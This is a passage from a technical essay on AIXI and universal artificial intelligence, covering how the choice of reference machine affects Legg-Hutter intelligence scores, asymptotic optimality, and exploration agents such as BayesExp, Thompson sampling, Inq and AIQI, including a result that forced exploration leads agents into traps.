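The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many states, so classes much smaller than AIXI's have the same problem. Leike extends the proof to stochastic policies. For these, α is an action that π takes with higher probability than the rival does, and the difference in value is smaller but still positive.

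AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal on every reference machine, and so is doing nothing.

### Weighted averages and universal intelligence

Hutter's second standard, balanced Pareto optimality, lets a gain in one environment make up for a loss in another. A policy π meets it, for given weights w, if every rival π̃ satisfies

sum over ν of w(ν) × (V(π, ν) − V(π̃, ν)) ≥ 0.

Value is linear in the weights, so the left-hand side equals V(π, ξ) − V(π̃, ξ). The condition therefore holds exactly when π maximizes value under ξ, as AIXI does by definition.

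The same quantity serves as a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychology and artificial intelligence, and condensed them into the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version, now known as Legg-Hutter intelligence, is

Υ(π) = sum over ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ),

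with weights 2^(−K(ν)). They bounded the total reward instead of discounting it and admitted only computable environments, but neither difference affects the argument here. They derived the measure from an ordering of agents in Hutter's earlier work, in which AIXI already came first.

Legg and Hutter wanted their definition of intelligence to be formal, objective and usable as a test. They rejected scores like IQ, which compare a person with a population, because machines can differ by many orders of magnitude. When discussing cultural bias in human tests, they remarked that someone has to decide how much each ability counts, and that a formal definition would face the same problem. In Υ, each environment counts according to its weight w, which the reference machine determines.

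Every policy scores above 0 because one environment in the class always gives reward 1, whatever the agent does, and below 1 because another always gives reward 0. The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward under ξ, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". Matching this agent's score is as hard as matching AIXI's.

No program can compute AIXI, so no computable policy reaches the highest score exactly. But a computable policy can get arbitrarily close by storing enough of AIXI's actions in a table. A table of the score-minimizing policy's actions can likewise get arbitrarily close to the lowest score.

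In the two-lever example, the one-bit change in program length that determined whether the agent ever tried B also reverses the ranking of two policies. Trying B scores higher than always pulling A when environment one's program is four bits longer than environment two's, but lower when it is five bits longer.

### Scores on another machine

AIXI gets the highest intelligence score when the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter proved three corollaries about what can happen when the priors differ.

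The first result keeps the intelligence measure fixed and changes the agent's prior. For any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture whose AIXI scores within ε of the minimum under ξ. To prove this, take a finite table of the twin sister's actions, long enough that following it scores within ε/2 of the minimum. This table is a computable policy, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate it so closely that their values differ by less than ε/2 in every environment.

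The second keeps the agent and rigs the measure. Let β be the first action that AIXI takes. Define an environment ν in which opening with β brings reward 0 forever and any other opening brings reward 1 forever, and let

ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ.

By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture. AIXI receives no reward in ν, so its score under ξ′ is at most ε. Any policy that starts differently from AIXI scores at least 1 − ε.

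For ε = 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.001. Suppose AIXI scores 0.8 under ξ, doing nothing scores 0.4, and doing nothing counts as an action other than β. Under ξ′, AIXI scores 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, and doing nothing scores 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.9994. An agent's actions after the first change its score by less than 0.001. No deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999, although Leike notes that stochastic ones can. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between β and another action as its first action scores about 0.5.

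The earlier machine that runs U only after ten ones is enough for this measure, with ν in place of ρ. Since ν depends only on AIXI's first action, its program is short, and the compilers can be short in both directions.

The ten-bit compiler guarantees very little about scores. Each environment keeps at least 1/1024 of its old weight. If the weights total 1, a policy that scored 0.8 on the old machine must score between 0.8/1024 (about 0.0008) and 1 − 0.2/1024 (about 0.9998) on the new one. A sequence predictor's error bound grows only with the logarithm of 1024, whereas a score can change by the full factor.

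The third corollary is that for every computable policy π, including the policy of doing nothing, and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which π scores within ε of the maximum. The proof again uses a dogmatic mixture for π. AIXI's value then differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, and therefore also under the mixture itself, where AIXI's value is the maximum.

A policy can be near the maximum in this sense and still have a low score. Under the dogmatic mixture, π keeps the score it had before, but the maximum falls close to that score. The rigged measure in the numerical example instead gives doing nothing a high score, 0.9994 out of a maximum of 1.

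### Optimality relative to a stated prior

Leike concludes that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain", and he considers this a serious challenge to Hutter's expectation of universal optimality. Of the optimality criteria he examines, he finds that only asymptotic optimality is both objective and demanding in general environments, and AIXI does not meet it. He and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

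AIXI is still optimal relative to a given prior, in the exact sense that no policy has a higher expected reward under that prior. This claim is not trivial in the way that Pareto optimality is, because under most priors a great many policies have a lower expected reward than AIXI. Any Bayesian decision-maker has the same guarantee that its chosen action is the best one given its beliefs.

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still claims optimality for AIXI in these terms. It defines universal AI as the agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score. It uses the score to frame its discussion of a continuum from human-level to superhuman systems, not as a measure to be applied literally. It also acknowledges that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice.

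The paper makes the stronger claim that, given the same training data, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake specialised algorithms eventually as a set of benchmarks broadens and approaches the Legg-Hutter score. But a set of tasks that includes every computable environment can weight them in many ways, and AIXI's guarantee holds only for the weights in its own prior.

Training data may narrow that gap. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, likewise expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score high on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. This is a good reply to the rigged measure, because nearly every sample would be ν. After many samples in which it opened with β and earned nothing, an AIXI with an ordinary prior would have little to lose by trying another action.

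Training the agent before the test is a poor remedy for the dogmatic prior. Training is just an earlier part of the agent's history, so the agent follows π through both training and the test as long as π's expected reward stays above ε.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that dependence on the reference machine may be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, a score based on a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would measure chess intelligence. Choosing a machine this way seems reasonable for comparing agents at a particular kind of task, but it gives up the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter sought in 2007.

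### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Another way to keep one scale is to exclude reference machines with a recognisable bias. Legg and Veness did this in a practical intelligence test, where the first bit of each program determines whether the environment's rewards change sign, so agents that act at random have an expected score of zero. Alexander and Hutter turned this technique into a general requirement and offered it as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what properties a reference machine should have besides universality.

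In their setting, rewards range from −1 to 1 and are not discounted. The class consists of computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. The dual of an environment is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent acts as the original would if every reward in the history had the opposite sign. Therefore, if an agent's expected total reward in an environment is V, its dual's expected total reward in the dual environment is −V.

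A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its dual. Alexander and Hutter show how to make any prefix-free universal machine symmetric, given a suitable encoding of histories. Each program must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. If it begins with POS, the rest of the program runs as before. If it begins with NEG, the machine negates the rewards in the history before the program reads it, and negates the rewards in the program's answer. Every program for an environment therefore has a corresponding program of the same length for the dual.

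On a symmetric machine, the dual agent's score is the negative of the original agent's. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0. Any reward it gets by luck in one environment is cancelled in the dual environment. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 0 instead of 0.9994. The effect of the environment ν also cancels, because its dual has the same weight and gives the opposite reward for every opening move.

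But someone can still rig a symmetric measure against an agent that responds to rewards. Suppose AIXI takes action α after a reward of 0.1 and action β after a reward of −0.1. An environment first gives a reward of 0.1, then −0.9 for α or 0.9 for β, and zero from then on. Its dual first gives −0.1, then 0.9 for α or −0.9 for β. AIXI totals −0.8 in the environment and −1.0 in its dual, while an agent with the opposite responses totals 1.0 and 0.8. If a symmetric machine gives this pair of environments most of the weight, AIXI scores near the bottom of the scale and the other agent near the top.

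Alexander and Hutter also use a reference machine dominated by one environment and its dual, but for a different purpose. Their environment first gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter the code of a Turing machine. If the agent does, the environment deducts 0.51, simulates the Turing machine, and adds 1 if it halts. The total reward is 0.5 if the Turing machine halts and −0.5 if it never does. A program that could compute the sign of every agent's score on this reference machine would therefore solve the halting problem.

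Doing nothing can also score 0 and still be close to the maximum. An environment that gives a reward of 0 at every step is its own dual, so symmetry allows it any weight. If it has almost all of the weight, every agent scores close to 0, and doing nothing is again within ε of the best score.

Alexander and Hutter sketch a similar symmetry for actions, in which relabelling them leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. This would rule out a bias toward one opening move over another, but not a bias toward an environment that gives reward only if the second action repeats the first, because that environment stays the same under every relabelling.

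## Whether experience corrects the prior, and what forced exploration adds

Asymptotic optimality is a standard whose definition contains no prior. Let V*(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy can reach in environment μ after history h. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment μ of the class, the shortfall

V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

goes to zero as π acts in μ and the history grows. An agent that met this standard in all computable environments would eventually overcome any bias in its reference machine. AIXI doesn't meet it on any machine, and the known remedies all make the agent explore even when exploring doesn't maximise its expected reward.

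When chance plays a part, "goes to zero" can mean several things. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that the shortfall go to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over all steps so far do so. Leike also uses optimality in mean, which requires that the expected shortfall go to zero. A strongly optimal policy is also optimal in the other two senses, but neither of those implies the other.

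Suppose one lever always pays 0.9 and another always pays 0.3, and an agent pulls the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of these pulls lowers the agent's value by 0.06. The pulls never stop, so the shortfall does not converge to zero and the agent is not strongly optimal. But they become rarer, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the average shortfall goes to zero, as weak optimality requires.

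All three versions compare values from the current history onwards. In a trap that no policy can escape, every policy therefore counts as optimal.

### Why every Bayesian agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 for every universal prior. The proof Leike gives starts from an environment μ with two actions.

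In μ, the action "stay" always gives a reward of 1/2. The action "explore" sends the agent through a row of states with zero reward, then back to the start. If the agent explores at step t, the row is as long as the effective horizon for a tolerance of 1/t, so at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the row grows from 66 steps at t = 1,000 to 132 at t = 1,000,000.

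Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in μ. Each time it starts exploring, its value in μ is at most 1/t. By on-policy convergence, the value it expects under ξ approaches its true value, so its expected value at those times goes to zero. But μ is deterministic and has given every percept so far probability 1, so its weight is still at least w(μ), and staying forever earns 1/2 in μ. Since AIXI maximizes expected value under ξ, its expected value is never below w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI explores only finitely often.

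Let t₀ be a step after AIXI has returned from its last exploration. Take an environment ν that agrees with μ up to t₀ and from then on gives reward 1 whenever the agent explores. AIXI perceives the same things in ν as in μ, so it never explores again and earns 1/2 at every step, while an agent that explored would earn 1. This permanent shortfall of 1/2 rules out all three versions of asymptotic optimality. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent settles for a strategy once it no longer expects further exploration to gain more reward than it loses.

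This failure is milder than the one a dogmatic prior causes, which can begin at the first step. Orseau's theorem guarantees only that for each prior there is some environment that changes after the agent has stopped exploring, and by then the agent may have explored a great deal. For w(μ) = 2^(−20), the contradiction in the proof cannot arise during the first two million steps, because until then 1/t is larger than w(μ)/2. A careful choice of reference machine can avoid a dogmatic prior, but Orseau's theorem applies whatever the choice. Leike and Hutter conclude that acting on any universal prior leads to too little exploration, so the agent keeps the prior's bias indefinitely.

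### When ordinary Bayesian learning is enough

Hutter also proved a positive result, the self-optimising theorem, about the histories that a policy π produces in the true environment μ. Suppose there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, on these histories, the value of πₜ from step t onwards approaches the best achievable value in every environment of the class. Then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ approaches the best achievable value in μ on the same histories.

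The proof compares weighted averages of shortfalls. Since π_ξ maximises the weighted average of values, its average shortfall is no larger than that of πₜ. The shortfall of π_ξ in μ is one term of its average, and no term is negative, so

w(μ | h) × [V*(μ, h) − V(π_ξ, μ, h)] ≤ sum over ν of w(ν | h) × [V*(ν, h) − V(πₜ, ν, h)].

The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption. With probability 1 the weight of μ does not go to zero, so the shortfall in μ must go to zero.

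Leike describes this theorem as a source of great confusion because Hutter doesn't state explicitly how the histories arise. If π explores thoroughly, an agent that takes over from π will act almost optimally, which is also the reasoning behind a supervised learning phase. But if AIXI produces its own histories, the policies πₜ must succeed on histories in which AIXI may have explored very little. An agent can't avoid this by exploring until it knows enough and then switching to π_ξ, because to decide when to switch, it would have to check that π_ξ is close to optimal in μ, and it doesn't know μ.

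For ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, suitable policies πₜ exist for every history. Each πₜ ignores everything before step t, explores, and then uses what it has found. Earlier mistakes do no lasting harm, because the agent can still reach every state and exploring to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps.

The discount function determines how much those steps reduce the agent's value. Suppose exploration takes 1,000 steps. With weights of 1/k², these steps carry about half of the remaining weight at age 1,000 but only 0.1% at age 1,000,000, so the loss from exploring tends to zero. With geometric discounting at 0.999, they carry 63% of the remaining weight at every age, and πₜ never gets close to the best achievable value. The theorem therefore covers this class only if the effective horizon grows without bound.

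With a bounded horizon, a Bayesian agent can fail even if its class contains only ergodic processes. Suppose that under one hypothesis, pulling lever B makes the agent pass through 100 states without reward before it returns to the levers. With a discount factor of 0.9, any reward after those states is discounted to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its value. A prior that gives this hypothesis enough weight has the same effect as a dogmatic prior, even though the agent could always return to the levers.

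### What no deterministic agent can do

Making the agent explore on a fixed schedule, the obvious remedy, does not achieve strong asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy achieves it in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable.

The proof uses two buttons, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up pays 1/2 and down pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that pressed down three times in a row infinitely often would have a value of at most 0.9³ × 1/2, or about 0.36, at the start of each run, so its value would not converge to the optimal 1/2. A strongly optimal agent must therefore reach some step T after which it never presses down three times in a row.

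The second environment is the same as the first until T, after which the third consecutive press of down gives a reward of 1, as does every later press of down. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at or below 0.5, whereas pressing down forever has value 0.81. Other discount functions change the number of presses required, but the agent's value always falls short by at least 1/4.

This construction requires the program to store a definite step T, and an agent that acts at random may not have one. Suppose the agent presses down at step t with probability 1/∛t, independently each time. This probability and the expected loss both go to zero. But the probability of three presses in a row is about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so such runs occur infinitely often with probability 1.

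Random exploration at a falling rate is still not enough in general. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) discuss an agent that tries a random action with probability 1/t. If the action "down" is rewarded only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, this agent explores at those steps only once on average over its entire life. A rate that falls more slowly would find these rewards but miss even rarer ones.

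Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run the policy's program and give reward 0 for the action the policy chooses and reward 1 for any other. With the discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. The agent has to explore for a full effective horizon at a time, because the reward may come only at the end of that horizon. With these weights, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so exploration takes up a constant share of its life.

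For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent by adding bursts of exploration to an agent much like AIXI. Lattimore later developed this idea into an agent that decides when to explore based on how much it expects to learn.

### Exploring for information

Lattimore's agent, BayesExp (2013), measures what it might learn by information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of its weights. Entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, about which environment is the true one. The agent uses a threshold εₜ that falls slowly to zero, and repeats these steps:

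1. Find the policy with the largest expected information gain within the effective horizon for tolerance εₜ.
2. If that gain is above εₜ, follow this policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, follow the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.

In the two-lever task, AIXI never pulls lever B if the program for environment one, where B gives a reward of 0.9, is five bits longer than the program for the other environment. The two environments then have weights 1/33 and 32/33, with an entropy of 0.196 bits, and a single pull of B removes all of this uncertainty. BayesExp therefore pulls B as soon as its threshold is below 0.196 bits.

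A dogmatic prior delays exploration by BayesExp but does not prevent it. Suppose the prior gives weight 1 − ε = 0.999 to the hypothesis that any pull of B leads to zero reward forever, and divides the remaining 0.001 equally between the two original environments. AIXI then pulls A forever. Pulling B and then A would reveal which of the three hypotheses is true, so the expected information gain from doing so equals their entropy, about 0.012 bits. If the exploration threshold is εₜ = 1/√t, it falls below this value after about 6,500 steps, and BayesExp then tries the two pulls.

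BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than its age, and if the threshold falls slowly enough. Cohen and colleagues explain that a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so bursts of exploration become rarer. Between bursts, the agent's beliefs about the effects of all action sequences are approximately accurate, including those it does not carry out.

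*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) first proved that an agent with a bounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. The agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information, and it considers explorations of many different lengths. The result does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because Inq's policy is stochastic.

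### Optimism and Thompson sampling

An optimistic agent acts as if the true environment were the most favourable one consistent with its evidence. In the two-lever task it pulls B at once, however small the weight of environment one. If B pays nothing, it rules out that environment and goes back to A. But optimism gives no guidance in the class of all computable environments, because for any history, some environment consistent with it gives reward 1 forever whatever the agent does next. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe optimism as weakly optimal only in a restricted set of environments.

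Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933, explores by drawing hypotheses at random. In the version for general environments, the agent draws one environment with probabilities equal to its current weights. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, defined by a tolerance that slowly falls to zero. It then updates the weights using what it has seen and draws again.

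*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) contains a proof that this agent is optimal in mean in any countable class of environments. Leike's thesis presents the same result and notes that it holds for every discount function. He also gives an intuition for why it works:

- Some environments have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment μ. Drawing one of these does no harm.
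- Some promise more reward than μ can give. If the agent acts on one of these, it earns less than expected, and the environment loses weight.
- Some promise less than μ can give. Acting on one of these may teach the agent nothing, but when it draws an environment of the harmless kind instead, it earns more than the pessimistic ones predicted, and they lose weight.

Since μ keeps a positive weight, the agent continues to draw harmless environments. In random environments, bad luck can also make a reward low, so the full proof instead shows that the expected distance between the mixture's predictions and those of an environment drawn according to the weights goes to zero along the agent's path.

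In the dogmatic example with ε = 0.001, environment one has a weight of 1/2002, so Thompson sampling selects it about once every 2,000 draws. The agent then pulls B and receives 0.9, which refutes the threat. The threat's large weight makes AIXI avoid B at every step, but it only makes Thompson sampling take longer to try B.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw. Leike gives an example in which the agent normally earns 1/2 per step, but pressing another button twice in a row might lead to a better reward from some unknown step onwards. The agent can never rule out that the two presses will work later, so it keeps trying them. With a discount factor of 0.9, going back right after the first press would be worth 0.45, but the agent is committed to the second press, so its value is at most 0.405. This shortfall of at least 0.045 recurs forever, although its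 probability at any given step goes to zero.

In 2015, Leike and Hutter regarded weak asymptotic optimality as the only useful notion of optimality left. The 2016 result added optimality in mean, and the agent Inq later achieved strong asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal too, but Leike, who proves that it is optimal in mean, leaves that question open.

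The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. In another of Leike's examples, there are n equally likely bandits. In each of them, lever 1 gives a reward of 1 − ε, one other lever gives 1, and the rest give 0. For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always pulls lever 1 gets 1 less total reward over 100 steps than an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and gets about 50 less.

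### Mistakes the agent can recover from

Regret measures such losses without discounting. The regret of π after m steps is the highest expected total reward any policy could have collected in those steps, minus the expected total reward of π. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step goes to zero.

No agent can guarantee this in all computable environments. Suppose one environment gives reward 1 forever if the agent opens with action A and 0 forever if it opens with B, and another does the reverse. However the agent chooses its first action, even by tossing a coin, its regret is m/2 or more in at least one of the two environments.

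Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable, meaning that as t grows, the highest value still achievable after t − 1 steps of any policy, however bad, approaches the value achievable after t − 1 steps of the optimal policy. In a recoverable environment, every policy that is optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

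Geometric discounting satisfies these conditions on the weights, but makes recoverability much harder to achieve. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that takes a wrong turn into the corridor of 100 states loses almost all of its value, at any age. Leike suggests weights of e^(−√k)/√k instead. For ε = 0.05, these give a horizon of about 6√t steps, or 6,000 steps at age 1,000,000. The corridor takes up only 5% of the remaining discount weight at that age, and 0.5% at age 100,000,000.

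### Predicting one's own rewards

BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all rely on a mixture of environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Kim and Lee, describes an agent called AIQI that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts its own return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes a given action now and then follows its own policy. Its hypotheses are programs that predict this return, rounded down to one of M levels, and it combines them in a Bayesian mixture.

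AIQI can't check a prediction until H more rewards have arrived, so it rotates through N separate predictors, where N is at least H. By the time a predictor's turn comes again, the agent has seen all the rewards needed to check that predictor's last prediction.

At each step, AIQI picks a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return. This is ε-greedy exploration, with τ as the exploration rate. Since τ never falls, AIQI doesn't miss rare opportunities the way an agent with a falling rate does, but its random actions keep reducing its reward.

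Suppose AIQI mostly pulls lever A, and lever B would pay 0.9. It occasionally pulls B by chance, then goes back to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return after B is about 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36, compared with 0.30 after A. Once the predictors learn this difference, AIQI prefers B, and its return after B rises towards 0.9.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be strongly optimal up to any tolerance ε above zero, meaning that its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. For ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions allow at most one random action in 2,000 steps and require at least 2,000 levels, a return over 73 steps and 117 predictors. Kim and Lee extend the proof to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts both its environment and its own actions, after adding the same random exploration to it. They consider the assumptions behind an earlier proof for Self-AIXI unjustified.

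These proofs require a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's class of hypotheses must contain the truth with positive weight. AIXI satisfies this condition in every computable environment. The condition is harder for AIQI to satisfy because the truth is the distribution of AIQI's own returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictors, which depend on the class of hypotheses. If the class contained only computable predictors, AIQI itself would not be computable, and the correct prediction of its returns might lie outside the class.

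The reflective oracles that Meulemans and colleagues use for agents that predict one another also remove this difficulty. Such an oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that may themselves consult it, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. If the class contains every predictor that such programs can estimate, AIQI can itself run as such a program, so the class contains the correct prediction of its returns. This works only if AIQI may break ties between equally good actions at random. Leike shows that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have.

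AIQI does worse than AIXI when another policy has produced the history. By the self-optimising theorem, AIXI acts almost optimally after such a history if some policy can do so in every environment of the class. AIQI would learn from the history the value of the other policy's actions when that policy also chose the later actions. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then remain far from optimal.

### Exploration leads into traps

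An agent that has to try everything will also try actions that destroy it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. An event stays accessible as long as the agent keeps reaching recognisable situations where following some computable course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, since an agent that receives almost the maximum reward forever has no reason to explore.

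The event Cohen and colleagues have in mind is the agent's destruction. A strongly optimal agent can't give up any course of action that it keeps having the chance to take, because in some environment consistent with all its evidence so far, that course leads to much more reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%. The only other possibility is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has that ability.

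The definition of optimality does not penalize this, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noted this in 2011 and thought it unavoidable in non-ergodic environments. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a hidden reward.

In the example with the blue and red buttons, AIXI never presses red, because it puts a weight of 0.7 on the environment where red is a trap. Thompson sampling draws the other environment with probability 0.3 each time it samples, so it eventually presses red. The agent's value then doubles from 0.5 to 1 if red is safe and falls to 0 if red is a trap.

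AIXI avoids actions that its prior predicts will lead to a trap, which protects it under a good prior but makes it avoid imaginary traps under a dogmatic one. Forced exploration corrects a dogmatic prior only by making the agent try such actions even when the prediction is correct. This is worthwhile in a recoverable environment, where a mistaken trial loses little reward in the long run but acting on a false prediction can lose reward forever. Where some mistakes are permanent, an agent can't be protected from both real traps and false predictions of them.

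Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the agent to be optimal in every environment. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor whenever it explores, and it explores more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple experiment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, who must already know which actions to avoid.

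### How long the correction takes

None of the guarantees for general environments sets a time limit. An agent can do nothing for a million steps, then switch to Thompson sampling, and still be optimal in mean. Leike would prefer bounds on the number of bad steps, but considers them impossible in this setting without further assumptions.

How long the agent takes depends on the weight of the true environment, and therefore on the reference machine. The table gives the time until each agent first pulls B in the two-lever task. Environment one is the true one, its program is d bits longer, and the discount factor is 0.9. BayesExp uses the threshold 1/√t. Thompson sampling keeps each draw for 29 steps, and its figures are averages.

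| Extra bits d | AIXI | BayesExp | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | 27 steps | 930 steps |
| 10 | never | 8,000 steps | 30,000 steps |
| 20 | never | 2.4 billion steps | 30 million steps |
| 100 | never | 10^56 steps | 4 × 10^31 steps |

Each extra bit doubles the wait for Thompson sampling. For BayesExp, it multiplies the wait by three or four, though these figures depend on the threshold. An agent could survive the delay caused by a difference of five or ten bits between two machines, but the delay from a 100-bit compiler would exceed any real agent's lifetime.

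AIQI's random actions don't depend on any weights. With two levers and one random action in 2,000 steps, it pulls B by chance about once in 4,000 steps, however long the program for the true environment is. The reference machine then affects only how fast the predictors learn from these pulls. But the proof of AIQI's optimality gives no useful time limit either. With the settings above, the guarantee applies only once the predictors' error falls below about 10^(−163). The agent may do well long before then, but the theorem does not show that it will.

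## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

Forced exploration is a slow way to correct for a bad reference machine, and it makes the agent try actions that may be traps. Choosing a better machine at the start would avoid both problems but requires a standard for comparing machines. Leike and Hutter report that, despite attempts to define a natural machine, "no answer is in sight".

### Machines that simulate one another

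The attempt they cite is by the physicist Markus Müller, whose *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts with two machines that print finite strings. Most people would call the first, U_nice, simple. The second, U_bad, has a built-in string s, the result of a million coin tosses. U_bad prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, U_bad runs the rest of it on U_nice. U_bad is therefore universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2, while U_nice gives it about 2^(−1,000,000).

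U_bad needs one extra bit to simulate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to simulate U_bad, because its program has to contain s. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to simulate in general. He therefore looks for weights W that satisfy

W(U) = sum over V of W(V) × P(V simulates U on random input),

so that a machine counts for a lot if machines that count for a lot often simulate it. The probability of a string would then be its average probability over all machines, with these weights.

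The same weights describe a random walk over machines. Once a machine has read one bit of its program, it treats the remaining input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. From U_bad it always moves to U_nice, because reading a 0 leads to a machine that isn't universal. To return to U_bad, it has to take the million bits of s by chance. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would be the weights.

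Müller proves that the random walk between universal machines has no stationary distribution. He constructs an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Mᵢ reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary universal machine U if they are all zeros and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. Each Mᵢ is universal because i zeros turn it into U. The walk moves from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, then 7/8 and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least this chance of never returning to it. Once it reaches M₁₁, 55 bits later, its chance of ever leaving the series is below 0.1%.

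Every universal machine can simulate M₁, so the walk can get lost this way from any starting point. In the long run, the walk spends a zero share of its time at each machine, so the shares cannot sum to 1, as a probability distribution requires. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly simulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

Restricting the walk to fewer machines can solve this problem. Müller's example allows only machines that restart as a fixed universal machine whenever a fixed string u of at least two bits appears in their input. Random input then keeps returning the walk to that universal machine, which has a weight of at least 1/4 if u has two bits. But the weights depend on u and the universal machine, and someone has to choose both.

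### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second argument is more general. Any computable rule σ that exchanges output strings one for one, such as swapping 0s and 1s, can be applied to the output of every machine in a set. If machine C simulated machine D after reading certain bits, C with renamed outputs simulates D with renamed outputs after reading the same bits. Compiler lengths and the random walk's proportions stay the same, but the probability of each string s moves to σ(s). If the pattern of simulation makes one set of machines natural, it makes every renamed copy of that set equally natural.

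Müller illustrates this with a gas in a box. One physicist writes down the particles' positions first and another writes down their velocities first, so they describe the same state with different strings. A rule like σ translates between the two descriptions. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The argument applies to any criterion that treats all encodings alike. A criterion can avoid it by starting from one fixed encoding, but the choice of encoding then needs its own justification.

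Renaming matters even more when some of the outputs are rewards. In the two-lever task, suppose σ swaps the rewards 0.9 and 0. A program for environment one, where lever B gives 0.9, then becomes a program for environment two, where B gives 0, and vice versa. If environment one needs five more bits than environment two on the original machine, the agent pulls A forever. On the renamed machine, environment one needs five fewer bits, and the agent pulls B at once. Comparing compilers cannot show which of these machines is the natural one.

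In his later work with Kelvin McQueen, Müller no longer looks for a preferred machine. They accept only predictions that hold for every universal machine and for every encoding that preserves which states can follow which, so inverting all bits, for example, must not change them. This is consistent with the 2006 result, but an agent that has to choose a lever on its first step cannot wait for a prediction that holds for every machine.

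### Short compilers and small languages

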